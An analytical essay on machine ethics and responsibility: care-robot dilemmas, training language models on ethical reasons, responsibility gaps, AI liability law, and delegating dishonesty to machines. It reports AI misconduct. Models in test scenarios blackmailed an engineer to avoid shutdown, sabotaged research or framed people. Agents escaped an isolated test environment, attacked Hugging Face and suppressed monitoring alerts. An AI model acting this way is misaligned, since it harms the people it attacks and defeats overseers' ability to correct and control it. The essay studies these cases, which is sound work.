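Two critics of machine ethics, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, brought Corti into this debate. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they argue that nobody has given a good reason for building AMAs. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation, as Corti is, from having a moral role, which people can keep for themselves. They say that if the aim is to stop machines from hurting people, engineers should make safe machines and call them "safe robots", because the word "moral" could lead users to believe that the robot cares about them.

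One of the critics' examples is a breathalyser that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner. If the device follows a strict rule against drunk driving, she is trapped. If it weighs consequences, it may let her drive, and she may then kill two people. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, agrees with the critics. He would never make a breathalyser an artificial moral agent, because its job is to keep everyone safe and moral computation could interfere with that.

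Formosa and Ryan give the most systematic reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They accept that ethical theories conflict but point out that people still agree about a great deal, including the laws of war and the main principles of medical ethics. They also argue that our inability to define ethics for a computer need not stop machines from learning it, since machines learned to play the board game Go like experts even though nobody could write down how. This answers only part of the worry, because engineers could use Go's score to tell whether a machine was getting better, while in ethics someone first has to decide what counts as better.

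Formosa and Ryan think engineers could already build a simple artificial moral agent. In an unavoidable crash, a car could count the pedestrians in each lane and swerve towards the smaller group, because its program represents maximising total happiness as the goal. That would make it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, though they call its judgement simplistic and leave open whether anyone should build it. A machine that computes with moral considerations can behave worse than one that just brakes.

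They also reply to the objection that AMAs would be too much like persons to use as servants. They say this car would have no moral status worth worrying about, so people could keep using it as a tool. A discontinuity thinker can easily accept that reply, because whether we wrong a machine by using it depends on whether it is a moral patient, and nothing suggests that a program that counts pedestrians is one.

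Fossa argues against "safe robots" with the example of a patient whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but her care robot goes on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. Nothing unsafe has happened, yet many people would think the robot's conduct was wrong.

This case shows that safety is too narrow a goal for designers. But they could have programmed the robot to stop feeding any patient who competently refuses food, so the case doesn't show that the robot needs to reason about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept such a fixed limit while still objecting to the name "moral machine". Fossa, who shares part of their worry about names, would also avoid "agent", and describes AMAs as tools that carry out functions with some sensitivity to moral constraints.

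Not all of the eight contributors want AMAs to be used. The roboticist Alan Winfield builds them in his laboratory to study moral behaviour, but doubts that anyone should release them. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code. Any robot can be hacked, but when a few lines contain all the ethical rules, an attacker knows exactly which lines to change. Reiter and colleagues found a similar spread of opinion in ten papers from 2017 to 2024. One openly favoured developing AMAs, two clearly opposed it, and seven took neither side.

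For designers, the disagreement over when fixed limits stop being enough matters more than the one over names. Rosas's answer, which resembles Wallach's, is that it depends on how wide a range of situations the machine will meet. A cash machine meets very few. A hospital's chatbot can follow a fixed rule about identity checks, but nobody can list in advance everything a frightened caller might say.

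### Whose values the machine carries out

Whichever method designers choose, they need to know which values to build in. Fossa calls this the problem of determining values and separates it from the problem of implementing them. Designers who want a machine to fit our shared values face the harder questions of what those values are, when they apply, and who should decide. He warns that designers may treat their own culture's values as everyone's, override people for their own good, or leave moral questions to technicians.

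Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give an example in which all three are possible. An elderly man asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The contributors to the joint reply handle it differently:

- The Andersons would have the robot consult the doctor's instructions. If the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, because it might be a sign of depression or might clash with the man's medicine, the robot contacts her and does not bring the wine.
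- Poulsen holds that a care robot's design should always put well-being before pleasure.
- The philosopher Erica Neely asks what the robot is for. If the man agreed to have a robot look after his health, it should probably refuse. If he bought it as an extra pair of hands, it should fetch the wine, just as a grabbing tool would. If he is dying and the aim is to keep him comfortable, the harm to his health may hardly matter.

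Neely's answer is the best of the three because it takes account of what the man agreed to. Poulsen's ordering seems too strict, since a competent adult may choose wine over a slightly longer life, and most of us would resent a nurse who never allowed it. But Neely's test depends on how the man consented. If his daughter chose the robot and he signed a form, the robot's purpose reflects what she wanted more than what he wanted.

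The Andersons get their robots' values from applied ethicists, and only from cases in which the ethicists agree. This protects patients from the whims of an individual programmer. But it also lets a small group of experts decide how far a machine may press a patient, and those experts could all share an assumption that the patients would reject. For example, cultures differ in how much say they give relatives over an old person's care. Reiter and colleagues note that existing models of machine ethics have hardly any way to add cultural influences, and that almost all assume the user cannot affect the output.

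Poulsen's remedy is to let each patient's priorities shape the robot's behavior, within limits its designers set. He reports that a study with 102 participants found such a care robot acceptable and usable. That is encouraging, but people can find a robot acceptable without having thought about the designers' limits. Winfield would require public consultation before anyone deployed an AMA.

### A limit that always wins

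Poulsen's method for building values in is to rank them. His example is a self-driving wheelchair with sensors that make it stop when something is close. An impatient user can take over the steering and speed, because the designers want to give him more independence. If he is about to hit something or someone, the chair locks him out of the controls and resumes driving itself.

The chair combines both methods. It stops at a fixed limit, and it gives up control in response to what this particular user values. The two never conflict, because safety comes first however much the user wants his freedom. An engineer can test a fixed limit thoroughly, and a user can learn exactly when it will apply. The limit also restricts the damage if the other part of the program goes wrong, which partly answers Winfield's worry about hacking, provided the limit doesn't depend on the same code.

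The limit is only as good as the designers' definition of danger. Suppose the user wants to push open a swing door with his footrest, as he did for years in his old wheelchair. The sensors detect the door as an obstacle, and the chair takes control from him every time. The designers can add an exception for doors, but only if they think of it. Putting safety first is also a moral choice, although it looks like a technical one. Many adults accept a small risk of bruises in return for going where they like, and they might put that freedom above safety when nobody else could get hurt.

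### Duties that change by the hour

The Andersons' best-known robot reminds patients to take their medicine. It uses prima facie duties, each of which carries weight but can be overridden by a stronger one. GlobalSpec, an engineering website, lists three considerations: the medicine's benefit, the harm the patient might suffer without it, and respect for her autonomy.

In slides hosted by Internet2 (2017), the Andersons describe a more capable robot for elderly people, with seven duties and six possible actions. The duties include keeping commitments, preventing harm and staying ready for work. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with her, warn her, notify someone or look for a task. It uses what it perceives, such as a refused medicine or a low battery, to build a table of how each action would affect each duty. It then uses an ethical principle to choose the preferable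 action.

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how the duties can change by the hour. A woman should take a heart tablet at 9:00, but she refuses when the robot reminds her. Every hour after that, the risk of harm rises by one point. The benefit she is losing also rises by one point an hour, but only up to two. Her refusal counts against bothering her, so the robot reminds her again only if the two scores add up to at least 3. Telling a nurse despite her refusal is a more serious intrusion, so that requires a total of 6.

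| Time | Harm | Lost benefit | Total | What the robot does if she still refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Leaves her alone |
| 11:00 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Reminds her again |
| 12:00 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Reminds her again |
| 13:00 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Notifies the nurse |

If the medicine is a painkiller she can safely do without, the harm stays at zero, so the total never goes above 2 and the robot drops the subject. This matches GlobalSpec's description of the real robot, which should back off when a patient refuses a painkiller but may insist or report the refusal if she would be at serious risk.

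The Andersons' program learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree, whereas the thresholds in this example are picked by hand. Suppose the ethicists agree that the robot should notify the nurse at 13:00 but not at noon. Any threshold above 5 and no higher than 6 fits both judgements. The robot can then apply the threshold to a tablet that the ethicists never discussed. If the harm from missing this second tablet rises by only half a point an hour, the total reaches 6 at 17:00.

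But with a threshold of 5.5, which fits the same two judgements, the robot would notify the nurse at 16:00. The agreed cases leave a range of possible thresholds, and something in the design of the learning program determines which one the robot uses. More cases would narrow the range if the ethicists kept agreeing.

This approach has an advantage over most machine learning because people can inspect the principle and the cases behind it. If the woman asks why the robot called the nurse, it can output the duties that outweighed her refusal. The Andersons also require their program to resolve contradictions between cases as it learns.

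It cannot easily tell one refusal from another. The woman may be confused, or she may know that the tablets make her dizzy and prefer to take them at bedtime. "Refused medication" is a single item on the Andersons' list of perceptions, so both refusals get the same response unless the designers add something. Fossa warns that turning a moral value into a parameter changes the value, and here respect for a person's decision has become a number that the harm has to exceed. Raising that number from 6 to 8 would delay the call to the nurse until 15:00. An engineer could make this change in seconds, perhaps because the nurses had complained about too many calls, and might not notice that it was a moral decision.

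### Training language models on reasons

The designers of an LLM have no such number to adjust. They influence its conduct mainly through the text and feedback they train it on, so they have to decide what to put in the examples. The examples can show the model just behaving well, or also explaining why it behaves that way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared the two approaches.

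The experiments follow up on earlier tests in which models played AI agents in fictional companies. In one story, the agent learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in stories like this one:

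| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

To get examples with more reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as telling the model to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty. They kept the answers in which the model resisted the temptation, deleted the instruction from the prompts, and trained the model on the result. The model learned to produce the reasoning without being instructed to.

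The last row is the most surprising, because in that training the model faced no temptation and used no tools. It only advised people who could get what they wanted by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude drafted the answers and then rewrote them to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

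Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They have strong evidence that the better answers were more effective, but they do not completely isolate the effect of the reasons. The most effective instruction also told the model to be transparent and to follow established rules, and rewriting an answer can improve it in several ways. Still, the first set of examples showed the right conduct every time and achieved little, so this was clearly not enough by itself.

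Some kinds of this training carry over to new situations better than others. Training on imitations of the test lowered the test scores without reducing misconduct in a separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this sort of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test's stories, but in situations very unlike them it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Training on the advice to users carried over better and did best in the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

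Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues found a method that carried over from giving advice to resisting temptation, but warned that their tests covered a limited set of situations. A model in general use will meet many situations that they did not test.

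Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it riskier to judge a model by the reasons it gives, so a designer also needs to check how the model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

The designer can also use the wheelchair's approach. The hospital's records system could block the release of an address until the caller has passed the identity check, whatever the chatbot outputs. The chatbot could then use everything it has learned to respond to the frightened caller, and a failure of its training would not be enough to reveal her address.

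### Whether a model trained on reasons still carries out given values

A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong seems to have more than a list of prohibitions, so one might think its relation to values is no longer merely mediated.

Fossa can reasonably answer that people at Anthropic wrote the constitution and chose the instructions. Claude wrote the training answers, but it wrote them to fit that document, and the researchers filtered out the examples of misconduct. The mortgage lender exercises the same kind of human approval over its system. The model was given the reasons along with the values, and it had no more control over the reasons than over the values.

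The instruction that worked best in the experiments makes the question harder. The model was told to say what it thinks of a rule it finds unjust and argue loudly for changing it, but to leave the final decision to humans. A model that does this questions values in a way that the mortgage system cannot. Fossa could reply that the model questions them because its developers wanted it to, and that it stops where they wanted it to.

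Parents do something similar when they encourage a child to argue about a rule but obey it in the meantime. But the child grows up and decides for herself which rules to keep, as most parents want her to, while developers train the model to go on deferring. They have good reason to, because the training carries over so unreliably. The Andersons likewise see an advantage in their robots not being full ethical agents, since they don't want machines that can act unethically.

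But if designers keep a model from acting on its own criticisms, its obedience is only weak evidence that it couldn't act on them. In such models, the distinction between carrying out values and setting them exists partly because designers maintain it. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether the model stayed within the values it was given, so a model that rejected one of those values for a good reason would probably have counted as a failure. They did not test whether a model could use some of its values to reject others, as the mercenary who became a peace activist did.

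Their results therefore fit Fossa's view but don't prove it. Training on reasons made the model better at applying the values it was given to situations nobody had listed. A chatbot that has learned why addresses are private might protect an address from a trick no one at the hospital had foreseen, but people would still decide when an address should be private.

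## What providers have to answer for

A provider is the organisation that offers a system to others. Suppose a software company supplies the hospital's chatbot. Its engineers test the identity check thoroughly, and the hospital's staff follow the instructions. Then an odd combination of phrases that nobody had thought to try causes the chatbot to give a patient's address to the wrong caller, and the patient has to move house. If the chatbot is not a moral agent, it makes no sense to blame it. Neither the engineers nor the hospital foresaw the mistake, so it may seem that nobody has to answer for it.

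### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the idea that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do, and control passes to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

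Machines that learn while they are in service don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
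2. A machine that learns in service changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of what such machines do.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. So machines will cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The argument applies to some systems better than others. An ordinary LLM's parameters do not change after release, so the company can at least test the exact version it sells. But Matthias would still count it as a black box, since nobody can inspect a neural network and see what it has learned, and testing cannot cover every conversation.

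The problem is the third step, which assumes that anyone who can't predict a particular error has too little control to be responsible for it. The lift's manufacturer can find out how often its lifts leave people waiting without being able to predict which executive will miss which meeting. Matthias rightly replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A drug company that knows one in a thousand patients will react badly to a new medicine should warn patients, even though it can't tell which of them will be affected.

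He also concedes in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main point when judging a provider.

### Answering for the release

The main reply to Matthias, which extends Johnson's point about the computer worm, is that a provider that releases a system it cannot predict is answerable for releasing it. Johnson (2014) develops the point in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, arguing that people who decide to use a machine that nobody understands or controls do not have to accept an arrangement in which nobody answers for what it does.

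She also objects to the assumption that technology is heading on its own towards uncontrollable machines. Researchers, funders, regulators and customers influence what gets built, and they could ask for machines that people can control. In her view, a responsibility gap could still open, but only if people chose it. She sees good reason not to, since developers who have to answer for their machines are under pressure to make them safe.

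This shows that a society can hold providers responsible, but not that they deserve it. A society could just as well decide to hold the hospital's postman responsible. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give a reason to choose the provider. A drunk driver may have too little control to avoid a crash, but we blame him because he could have stayed out of the car. This is indirect blame, and it can pass from one agent to another. If you sabotage someone's car, you may be to blame if she crashes. Similarly, the engineers of a self-driving car can be to blame for a crash if their negligence led to it, even though none of them was nearby.

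Indirect blame requires an earlier fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. She was not careless, so nobody is to blame. They think that in every supposed responsibility gap, either somebody is indirectly to blame or the harm was an accident for which nobody should be blamed.

They also argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, there is a gap when blame is fitting but there is no human being to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do the impossible. So the two halves of the definition cannot both be true. The argument works against their definition, but I doubt it would comfort anyone who was already worried, because a person can be troubled that machines will do more and more serious harm for which nobody deserves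 blame without thinking that blame is fitting. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the concept defective, but proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, one about knowledge and the other about control.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks instead propose the idea of a control gap, which is more useful to a provider. A machine has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate, so that it exposes people to unacceptable risks. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps, even if nobody has been hurt yet. They can do this through safety engineering or human control, among other methods. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because we forgive some human failings that nobody needs to build into a machine.

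A provider probably has to foresee the kind of harm its system could cause, but not the exact way it happens. The details of an accident are often unpredictable even when the accident itself is predictable. The company in the example did not foresee the odd phrases, but if it knew that callers can sometimes talk chatbots into revealing information, it should have planned for that, for instance with a block in the records system.

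### Blame, payment and explanation

Matthias says he will mostly discuss moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. This makes his responsibility gap look wider than it is, because a provider can owe three different things after an accident, each under different conditions.

Blame requires fault, either in particular people or in an organisation. An organisation's fault may lie in its procedures, for example if it rewards staff for releasing products early but not for finding problems.

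Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss, and the law can impose it without fault. Suppose a further check of each hospital's installation would cost the company $20,000. If the check would remove a 10% chance of a $500,000 harm, the expected saving is $50,000, and skipping the check looks careless. If it would remove only a 1% chance, the expected saving is $5,000, and skipping it looks reasonable, although many people would want a wider margin of safety when the harm is an injury rather than a financial loss.

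Now suppose the company reasonably skips the check at 100 hospitals. It should expect about one such harm. Under a rule that requires fault, the injured patient bears the whole $500,000 loss and has no way to spread it. Under strict liability, the company bears the loss, which comes to $5,000 per hospital, and it can insure against that or add it to the price. This is a good argument for strict liability, but it doesn't show whether the company behaved badly.

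The duty to explain extends even further. Johnson uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Many people contribute to a technology, so each may have to explain a different part: the design, the components, the instructions or the use. The patient who had to move deserves an explanation even if nobody was at fault, because without one she can't tell whether anybody was.

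Providers need records to explain what their machines did. Winfield and his colleague Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and internal states, as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. The explanation a chatbot generates for its own mistake cannot replace such records.

### Licensing machines as moral agents

The philosopher Christian List makes a very different proposal in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He begins with corporations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Many philosophers think that in such cases the company itself should be held responsible, as an agent distinct from its members.

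List thinks AI systems could produce the same shortfall. He accepts that the people who operate, authorise or design a system are responsible for it, but he thinks their shares may not add up to the responsibility we would assign to a human who had done the same thing. He also does not think that making a system is enough to make people fully responsible for what it does, since parents make their children who they are but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults.

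For List, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. A well-run company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee, and outsiders can challenge its decisions and get reasons for them. List sees no barrier in principle to a machine meeting these conditions, though he says existing systems do not yet do so.

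List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Engineers would build the systems to be moral agents. As a backup, named people or organisations would take over full responsibility. Either arrangement might need to be backed by assets or insurance. Where making a system a responsible agent is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability for its owners or operators. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping the consequences of a harmful decision by claiming that "the algorithm did it".

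Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to his comparison with a human being. They say that if a machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison, and we don't think blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase. They are right that the human comparison cannot show by itself that blame is missing. But nobody puts a toddler in charge of hospital records, and we would expect anyone who did to explain that decision.

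In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that machines are relevantly similar. He thinks a designer's influence on a machine is like covert manipulation, as when Mele's brainwashers manipulate Beth. People design companies too, but they don't design the wills of a company's members, who can rewrite its goals. A machine has no such members, and rewriting its own code would not free it, for much the same reason Hew gave. Courtenage leaves open the possibility that a very loose design might give a machine enough freedom, as with a robot that has to learn for itself how to make people happy.

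This argument has the same problems as other arguments from manipulation, including the difficulty of saying why a human upbringing is different. But it points to a practical difference that remains despite these problems. When a regulator fines a company, its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, and those people can change how the company works. A fine on a chatbot comes out of a fund that somebody else filled, and the chatbot improves only if engineers retrain it.

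A discontinuity thinker can accept most of List's scheme but reject the option of licensing a machine because it is a moral agent. If present machines are not moral agents, none of them can qualify that way, so List's backup applies to all of them. Building a system to weigh moral considerations well may still be a condition of using it, because that makes it safer to rely on, but it doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility. Keeping the rejected option available also carries a risk. An LLM can already write persuasive moral judgements and defend them when challenged, so a company might try to get its product certified as responsible in order to reduce its own responsibility. List's demand for assets and insurance would protect victims from the worst of this, but it would not establish whose decisions should be examined.

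The approach answers part of the original question by ruling out the machine as a candidate for blame. It leaves open how to divide responsibility among the designer, the provider and the user, all of whom Johnson's account of artefacts already included, and whether liability should be strict or depend on fault. A provider's liability also doesn't depend on the approach being true. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though employees are moral agents if anyone is. Someone who believed the chatbot was a moral agent could treat it like an employee and still hold the company liable.

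### What courts and legislatures have done

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal dealt with the simplest form of the excuse. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline, whose actual policy did not allow claims after travel, refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

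The tribunal read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The claim was small, and the decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not need a theory of moral agency to decide the case. The airline could hardly have shifted responsibility to an employee who gave Moffatt the same wrong answer by telephone.

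California has put a similar idea into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So the company that supplied the chatbot could not argue that the chatbot acted by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, and a court would have to consider that.

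The European Union goes further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) lists its new features as a broader definition of defect, stronger duties to disclose evidence, and a presumption of causation that can help victims of complex technology. The directive expressly covers software, including AI, and courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

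The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but a loss of privacy or money alone is not enough. A patient injured by a faulty dosing program could claim under it, but the patient who had to move house probably could not and would have to rely on other law, such as data protection. Manufacturers also normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This leaves a small part of Matthias's gap open even under strict liability, although a manufacturer has to show much more than its own engineers' failure to foresee the defect. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but has withdrawn it.

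The EU's AI Act concentrates on what organisations must do before anything goes wrong. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their use. Providers of these systems must:

- manage their risks and check the quality of their training data;
- document how they work and make them keep logs;
- give deployers usable instructions and design the systems so that people can oversee them;
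- make them suitably accurate, robust and secure;
- monitor them after sale and report serious incidents.

Deployers, the Act's term for professional users, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. If they suspect a serious risk, they must tell the provider and stop using the system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it can become responsible for the provider's duties.

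Most of this is not yet binding. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An assessor in December 2026 can use the duties as a description of good practice but cannot yet accuse a provider of breaking them.

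Czyszczoń tests Moor's four classes against this legislation. He finds that they still separate passive devices from machines that make decisions, but do not show who should be accountable when a system generates or learns something its makers did not specify. He adds an index of complexity, autonomy and predictability. Providers have to do more to manage risk when a system is more complex, more autonomous systems need more human oversight, and being able to trace and interpret outputs matters more when a system is less predictable. He also points out that accountability can shift from developers towards deployers as a system moves into everyday use.

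These are sensible questions, but the index is a proposal without tested thresholds, and it leaves out what a system is used for, which the Act considers first. A program that scores mortgage applicants could be low on complexity and autonomy and highly predictable, but it would still be high-risk because it determines who can borrow. Corti, which assesses emergency calls, is probably high-risk too. A recommender that weighs moral considerations before picking a film belongs in a higher one of Moor's classes than the mortgage program, but far fewer duties may apply to it. Czyszczoń overstates the Act's reach in saying that it treats most contemporary systems as high-risk.

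He also describes moral agency as something people can in effect delegate to a system. A discontinuity thinker would say that people delegate a task and keep the responsibility. The index works just as well under that description.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI in November. The case shows why it is worth distinguishing between what a company has admitted, what investigators have found and what its opponents allege.

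OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed its controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The newspaper reports that the attack lasted six days, but California's complaint puts it at about two and a half.

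The remaining claims are allegations that no court has ruled on. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. He is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants civil penalties, the surrender of any resulting profits, and court orders to change the company's practices.

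OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. He did not suggest, as in the Air Canada defence, that the agents should answer for themselves. But the state calls the attack foreseeable, and his reply makes that harder to deny if every major lab knew about the problem before July. The reply is more helpful to OpenAI if the labs identified the problem only afterwards.

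The 80 incidents would support a claim of foreseeability only if enough of them came before the break-in and resembled it. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That may be a good reason for a court to order better safeguards now, but a discovery in October does not show what the company should have expected in July.

Providers can meet their duty to explain before the court rules. OpenAI published its own findings and let outsiders investigate, which is much more than many companies do after an accident. But Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed. If the state's figures are right, the public heard about only a third of the incidents.

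OpenAI designed these agents, ran them and chose the test, so it can't blame another company's design or a careless customer. It had not yet offered the models to anyone, and the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so the Act's main duties would come too late for a case like this. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to anything. A developer's responsibility to outsiders has to begin when it first runs a system that could reach them.

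### Duties and the failures they prevent

Some of the duties below are already law in some places, and others follow from the arguments about indirect blame and control. All of them apply to organisations and the people in them, whatever the machine turns out to be.

| What the provider should do | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Contain a system securely before testing what it can do | The test harms people who never agreed to take part |
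| Estimate how often the system will go wrong, and how badly, before release | The provider sells a risk nobody has measured and later calls the harm unforeseeable |
| Narrow the system's task or hold it back if the risk is too high | A machine works where it lacks the control the job requires |
| Tell buyers about known limits and dangers | A hospital relies on the system for something it cannot do |
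| Keep records that investigators can use | Nobody can find out what happened, or whether anyone was at fault |
| Monitor the system after release and correct or withdraw it | A known fault goes on hurting people |
| Report serious incidents and explain them to those affected | Victims cannot tell an accident from negligence, and other companies repeat it |
| Carry insurance or set money aside | The victim bears the whole loss when nobody is to blame |
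| Name the people who approve each release | Responsibility gets lost among the many who contributed |

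## What users have to do

However careful the provider is, a hospital still has to decide which jobs to give its chatbot, what goals to set for it, and how to use its answers. The EU's legal duties for deployers cover some of these decisions. But a hospital could fulfil every one of those duties and still use the chatbot for something its staff would be ashamed to do themselves.

### Asking for what one would not do oneself

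Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They used a standard test of honesty in which participants see ten rolls of a die, report each result, and earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

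In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- They wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2".
- They trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes.
- They set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

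The second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered the program could report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them used the program, and the table includes only those who did. The honesty rates were nearly the same in both experiments.

| How participants reported | First experiment | Second experiment | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152 people | 205 people | about 95% |
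| Program with written rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Program trained on examples | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Program with a dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how far each method lets people avoid admitting to themselves that they are cheating. Anyone who cheats by writing rules has to write something like "if it is a 1, report a 6". With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the program to find a dishonest way to get it.

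The 15% figure may partly reflect how the dial was scored. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who stopped one position short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main results held when the researchers measured the size of the reported rolls instead, and changing the dial's labels made little difference, but neither check makes the dial fully comparable with the other methods. The fall from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, is harder to explain this way, because the rules make it obvious what the program will report.

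People usually instruct an LLM in ordinary language, so the researchers also asked 390 participants to write instructions for a chatbot and for another person. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between the chatbot and the person. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted the chatbot to declare 83% of their earnings and a person to declare 85%. So when people have to put the request into words, instructing a machine rather than a person does not seem to make them much more dishonest.

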